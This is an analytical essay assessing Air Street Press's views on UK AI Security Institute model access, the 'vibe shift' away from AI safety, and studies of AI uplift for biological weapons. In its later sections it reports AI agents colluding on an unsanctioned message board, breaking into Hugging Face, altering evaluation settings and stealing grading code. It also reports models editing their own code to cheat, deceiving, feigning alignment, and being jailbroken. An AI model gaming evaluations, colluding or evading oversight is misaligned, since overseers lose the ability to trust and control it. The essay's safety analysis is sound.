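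In May, Air Street Press reported that Google DeepMind was the only leading laboratory to have let AISI test a model before full release, and suggested two reasons why others held back. First, even a short delay for testing could be damaging. Air Street had privately heard of companies scrapping entire releases because a competitor had overtaken them days before launch. Second, a company that gave early access to one country besides the United States might have to give it to many. Air Street concluded that it is difficult to lead on safety without leading in capabilities.

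TIME's account supports the point about precedent. The companies refused to hand over their weights partly because they thought other governments, democratic or not, would then ask for the same.

Two months later the newsletter contradicted its own report about Google DeepMind. In the July issue, Air Street Press wrote that Anthropic had submitted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to AISI before release, "to our knowledge, the first time a major lab has done this". The May version was closer to the truth. Three people with knowledge of the matter later told TIME that AISI had tested Google's Gemini Ultra before its launch, months before Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Hersey (2024), in *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute*, understood at the time that AISI had received models from both companies. Anthropic's submission was unusual because the company announced it.

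Air Street was also skeptical of the diplomacy around AISI. In its June issue, it compared the safety commitments that AI companies signed at the Seoul summit to a customer's non-binding letter of interest, which any founder knows is worthless. It noted that the main statement had leaked before the summit began, and asked whether such events were a good use of anyone's time.

The comparison with a letter of interest was too dismissive. The companies promised in Seoul to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, and California's SB 53 later required the largest developers to do something similar. Legislators can learn from a voluntary commitment what companies are able to do, even if some signatories fail to keep it.

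The newsletter was just as brisk with the interim scientific report on AI risks that the Bletchley summit had commissioned from a panel led by Bengio. It noted that the report did not list extinction as a risk and that scientists disagreed strongly about what AI could do and how fast it was developing. Its one-word verdict was "Unsurprising." But the report did discuss people losing control of AI systems, the scenario behind most warnings of extinction. A clear account of where scientists disagree also helps governments decide whether to regulate.

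In its July issue, Air Street expected the new Labour government to pass limited legislation on the most powerful models, but thought Keir Starmer was less interested in AI than Sunak had been. Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* (2024) reported that Labour planned to put AISI on a statutory footing and introduce rules for the few developers of the most powerful models. Yet Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* found no AI bill in the legislative programme announced that July. The government then cancelled £1.3 billion of planned spending on computing, and in September the newsletter said Britain lacked "a basic degree of seriousness" about AI.

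By around the end of the year, Air Street had changed its mind about the institute. In *Vibe shifts*, an Air Street Press essay on existential risk, it wrote that Britain had built a "genuinely world-leading institution" despite initial scepticism, without mentioning that it had been one of the sceptics. The essay's evidence was that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all submitted their most powerful models to AISI or its American counterpart before release. By January 2025 AISI had tested 16 models, at least three of them before launch. But it often kept its results private, so outsiders could not tell whether companies had acted on them.

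### AISI's access to models since 2024

After Air Street changed its mind, it was still unclear whether a state without most of the leading laboratories could secure access to their models. On 14 February 2025 the institute became the AI Security Institute. The following month Google DeepMind, which had been the first to cooperate, released Gemini 2.5 Pro without giving AISI access beforehand. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, observed that no rules required developers to share their models, although OpenAI and Anthropic were then working more closely with the testers.

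Voluntary access could still be valuable. According to CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in OpenAI's GPT-5 that would have let users develop biological weapons, all of which were fixed before release. This is better evidence of AISI's value than the number of models it has tested. By 2026, AISI had access agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

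In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, described this as the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. A year earlier, Anthropic had said that it gave government researchers access to its systems at several stages of development (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). Ticong noted that AISI could still test the model later, but too late for its findings to change the safeguards before launch.

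Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had held back a second model and that OpenAI might do the same. Anthropic had recently paused some outside cyber tests after its models misbehaved in them, but the main obstacle seems to have been the American government. On 12 October, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reported that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had said AISI would keep its early access after a White House hold.

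Air Street's argument of May 2024 therefore held up better than its later praise of AISI might suggest. Britain got access to frontier models, and good testers made that access useful to the companies. But the access depended on the companies' goodwill and, by 2026, on the US government's as well. A British law could not fully replace that goodwill while most leading developers were American. AISI was again publishing tests of new OpenAI models by 1 December.

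## The claim of a vibe shift away from AI safety

Air Street's praise for AISI appeared in an essay about the cooling of the public debate on existential risk. In the newsletter's February 2024 issue, Air Street Press had already observed that the "AI apocalypse" had slipped down the agenda at that year's World Economic Forum in Davos. It forecast that the benefits of AI would get more airtime in 2024 than existential safety.

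By October, Air Street was reporting the change as fact. *State of AI Report* (Benaich and Chalmers, 2024) described a "vibe-shift from safety to acceleration" among companies that had warned of human extinction and now needed to sell products. One slide read "2023: AI is dangerous 2024: Plz use my app". *Welcome to State of AI Report 2024* (Benaich, 2024) added that the discussion had cooled especially since November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and an employee revolt helped bring him back.

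*Vibe shifts: is AI still an existential risk?* makes the argument most fully. The essay came out shortly before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although it calls the October 2024 report "this year's". It is missing from Air Street Press's 2024 site map, the 2025 site map lists it just after a post dated 10 January, and Benaich released the podcast version on 17 January 2025. Air Street already knew who had won the election, so the essay's political explanation was hindsight, whereas the February forecast was a correct prediction.

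In 2023 the editors' introduction to Asterisk's *03*, a magazine issue about AI, had used the same phrase for the opposite change, noting "a vibe shift" towards worry. *Time* had run a cover story, Hinton and Bengio had spoken out, and Sunak had called AI an existential risk. "Our moms are scared," the editors wrote. The mood reversed within about a year, which is a reason not to treat it as a measure of the danger.

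### Five explanations

The essay's first explanation is that safety advocates had won much of what they wanted. Governments had built institutes that tested models before release, American national security bodies had early access to OpenAI's o1 model, and the labs were publishing far more safety research. These gains were real, but most depended on voluntary cooperation or on Biden's executive order. In October, Benaich had warned that a president could revoke that order "at the stroke of a pen".

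Air Street also thought that much of the new research wasn't frightening, because many of the attacks worked only under contrived conditions. One experiment in the October report fits this description. Anthropic trained models in a series of environments that offered growing opportunities to cheat, and some models even edited their own code. But the most severe behaviour occurred in only 45 of 32,768 trials, about 0.14%, even though the researchers had done their best to encourage it.

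Other findings in the same report fit less well. Benaich and Chalmers wrote that every proposed fix for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) had failed. Hobbyists had broken one of OpenAI's new defences within hours. AISI had expressed alarm that leading models complied with harmful requests "under relatively simple attacks", which the essay did not mention.

Air Street Press also pointed to predictions that had not come true. It called biological misuse "more hypothetical than real" and said AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, were too brittle for the most sophisticated attacks. It noted that AI-generated misinformation had not wrecked any major election. The evidence was best on elections. Benaich and Chalmers cited an Alan Turing Institute study, which found that AI-enabled disinformation had no impact on the British and European elections of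 2024 and reached mainly small groups of partisans.

The essay's commercial explanation was that AI companies had to raise money and find customers, and rules like California's would make both harder. As in its essay on SB 1047, Air Street rejected the idea that the companies' earlier warnings were a ploy to burden competitors.

The need for revenue is a plausible cause of the shift. FirstMark, a venture capital firm that interviewed Benaich about the report, summarised the new mood as a "monetization race". SB 1047 is a less plausible cause, because Air Street had noticed the change at Davos in January 2024, before Wiener introduced the bill in February. The crisis at OpenAI fits the timing better, but the essay does not mention it.

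Finally, Air Street pointed to Trump's return. Technology companies had begun presenting themselves as champions of American values, and Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic now allowed military uses of their models. Air Street expected the new administration to care little about safety, although it had dismissed such predictions two months earlier.

If companies talk less about a risk because the subject hurts sales or annoys a president, their silence is not evidence that the risk has fallen. Air Street's opening example has a similar weakness. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned Congress about biological weapons in 2023, then wrote *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 15,000-word essay on the benefits of AI, in 2024. But the essay also argued that most people underestimate how bad the risks could be.

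### Two experiments on biological weapons

Air Street's view of biological misuse drew on two studies it had summarised in February. One was RAND's exercise with role-playing attackers. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) based its main comparison on 12 teams of three people. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet, and two teams also had one of two language models, which RAND did not name. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours.

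Eight experts scored the written plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), four for biological feasibility and four for operational feasibility. The researchers combined the two scores, B and O, into a measure of viability:

V = √(B × O)

This formula penalises a plan that is weak in either respect. One team scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, which gives √(1.25 × 4.50) ≈ 2.37. An ordinary average would have been 2.88.

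The teams with only the internet averaged 3.52, and those with a model averaged 3.30. The difference of 0.22 had a p-value of 0.64, so chance alone would often produce a gap at least that large. No plan reached the "satisfactory" range, which starts at 7.

But 12 teams are too few to detect a modest effect. The published scores imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with a model to about 0.8 points better, so the experiment gave no evidence that the models helped but could not rule out that they helped somewhat. Mouton and colleagues thought differences between the teams' members probably mattered much more than access to a model. They tested models from the summer of 2023, studied planning but not laboratory work, and advised continued monitoring.

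Another limitation, which matters for Air Street's defence of open-weight models, is that one of the two models refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to searching the internet. The result therefore partly reflected that model's safeguards, which users can remove from an open-weight model. Benaich and Chalmers had themselves covered research showing that altering a single direction in a model's internal representations can make it comply with harmful requests.

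RAND itself had encouraged the newsletter's sweeping interpretation of the study. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quoted the researchers as saying, without qualification, that chatbots did not make biological attacks by non-state groups any more likely. The report's findings were more carefully worded.

The other, larger study, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students on five stages of creating a biological threat. Half of each group had only the internet, and half also had GPT-4. The biologists with GPT-4 used a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. The graders did not know who had used the model.

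On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 was associated with gains in accuracy of 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, and gains in completeness of 0.82 and 0.41 respectively. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and said none of the differences was statistically significant.

Air Street overstated the case in February when it wrote that the result was "far from being statistically significant". Researchers who test many outcomes will find some differences by luck, so OpenAI applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. Five measures, five tasks and two groups would make 50 tests, for a threshold of 0.05 / 50 = 0.001. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had looked only at total accuracy, without the correction.

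It would be wrong to single out the accuracy result afterwards for being more alarming. But the correction reduces false alarms by making real effects easier to miss, and OpenAI argued that in this field a missed danger could do far more harm than a false alarm. In October Benaich and Chalmers reported only the gains in completeness, omitting the biologists' larger gain in accuracy.

OpenAI's study also contained evidence for Air Street's view. Dangerous instructions were easy to find without AI, yet bioterrorism has been rare, which suggests that laboratory access and practical skill are the real obstacles. The participants worked for at most five hours and built nothing. Pellat, Bommasani and colleagues, who reviewed the wider research, argued that a confident answer requires a sound account of how AI would help an attacker and a robust way to test it. Neither study came close to settling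 the question, so Air Street could fairly say in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated a large effect, but not that the studies had ruled one out.

### Less talk and less government action

"Vibe shift" can mean that people talk less about the risk from AI, that governments do less about it, or that the risk is smaller. Air Street's October report described governments as copying Britain's work on safety, and Air Street never claimed that they had stopped acting. But its essay doesn't clearly separate the mood about the risk from the size of the risk.

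The evidence that people talk less about AI safety is mostly anecdotal, but observers with different views agree that they do. Rohit Krishnan described a similar change in Freethink's *The AI vibe shift*. In March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* said people had started using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties, and had stopped discussing the end of the world.

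The economist Tyler Cowen had gone further in May 2024, when he declared the AI safety movement dead. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as TheZvi, disagreed. Mowshowitz was closer to the truth, since the movement got SB 1047 through both houses of California's legislature that August. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* reported on interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety, including Hinton and Bengio, and found them still committed to their cause despite the change in mood.

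In January 2025 *Fortune* described AI policy as turning from safety to action. American federal policy soon did, when Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office. In February France hosted the next international summit, which it had named the AI Action Summit. Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration. Air Street deserves credit for seeing this shift early, since Benaich and Chalmers had noticed in October 2024 that France wanted to move the summits away from safety.

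While the US federal government did less to regulate AI, the EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply and California passed SB 53. Air Street's political explanation accounted well for how companies behaved towards the federal government, but it did not describe every government's policy.

The American politics of AI then began to change again. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Transformer judged that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that campaign groups favouring AI safety had done well while the industry's groups had done poorly. It considered strong federal legislation much more likely, although Trump would still have to sign it. According to the law firm WilmerHale, candidates campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, so the change was not simply a return to the fears of 2023.

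### Whether the risk is smaller

Air Street's argument that the feared capabilities had not arrived is now out of date, though its remark about brittle agents was reasonable at the time. In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR described how OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored.

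This also weakens the claim that safety research studied mostly contrived cases. Mowshowitz quoted OpenAI's account that five of the agents ran commands on the company's research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. That closely resembles the cheating that Anthropic had provoked in 45 of 32,768 trials two years earlier. Behaviour that is rare in an experiment can still be an early sign of what more capable systems will do.

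On 1 December AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra did so at a median cost of $168. The test was easier than a real attack because OpenAI's safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. But an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

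The evidence on biological weapons is less direct. Fortune (2025) reported that in June 2025 Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the company's high-risk level. OpenAI later gave that classification to ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and do multi-step research. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, the company saw a risk that the agent could meaningfully help novices. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* rejected the idea of waiting for an attack before deciding which safeguards were sufficient.

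RAND's later publications also expressed more concern. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that safety assessments relied too heavily on the assumption that attackers cannot learn tacit knowledge, or practical skill, from text. They based their argument on case studies and did not repeat the 2024 experiment with newer models. In August 2026, Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* described another RAND report, which called the risk potentially catastrophic but manageable and proposed nine ways to reduce it.

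Developers now restrict access partly for this reason. In November 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 has strong biological and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations in biomedical research or cybersecurity can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* similarly promises wider access for vetted defenders. These precautions don't measure the danger, but they show that companies with strong commercial reasons to make their products easy to use now think the risk justifies restrictions.

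The need for revenue did not always outweigh safety, either. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. The decision delayed OpenAI, but it kept its place in the market by releasing GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

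Air Street has partly changed its position. The 2025 State of AI Report still said the debate about existential risk had cooled, but it also warned that models could now imitate alignment under supervision. In a later summary of the 2024 edition, Benaich wrote of "a changing public debate about AI risk" instead of safety giving way to acceleration. He added that neither the new defences nor the research into models' inner workings had shown complex systems to be "fully understood or reliably safe".
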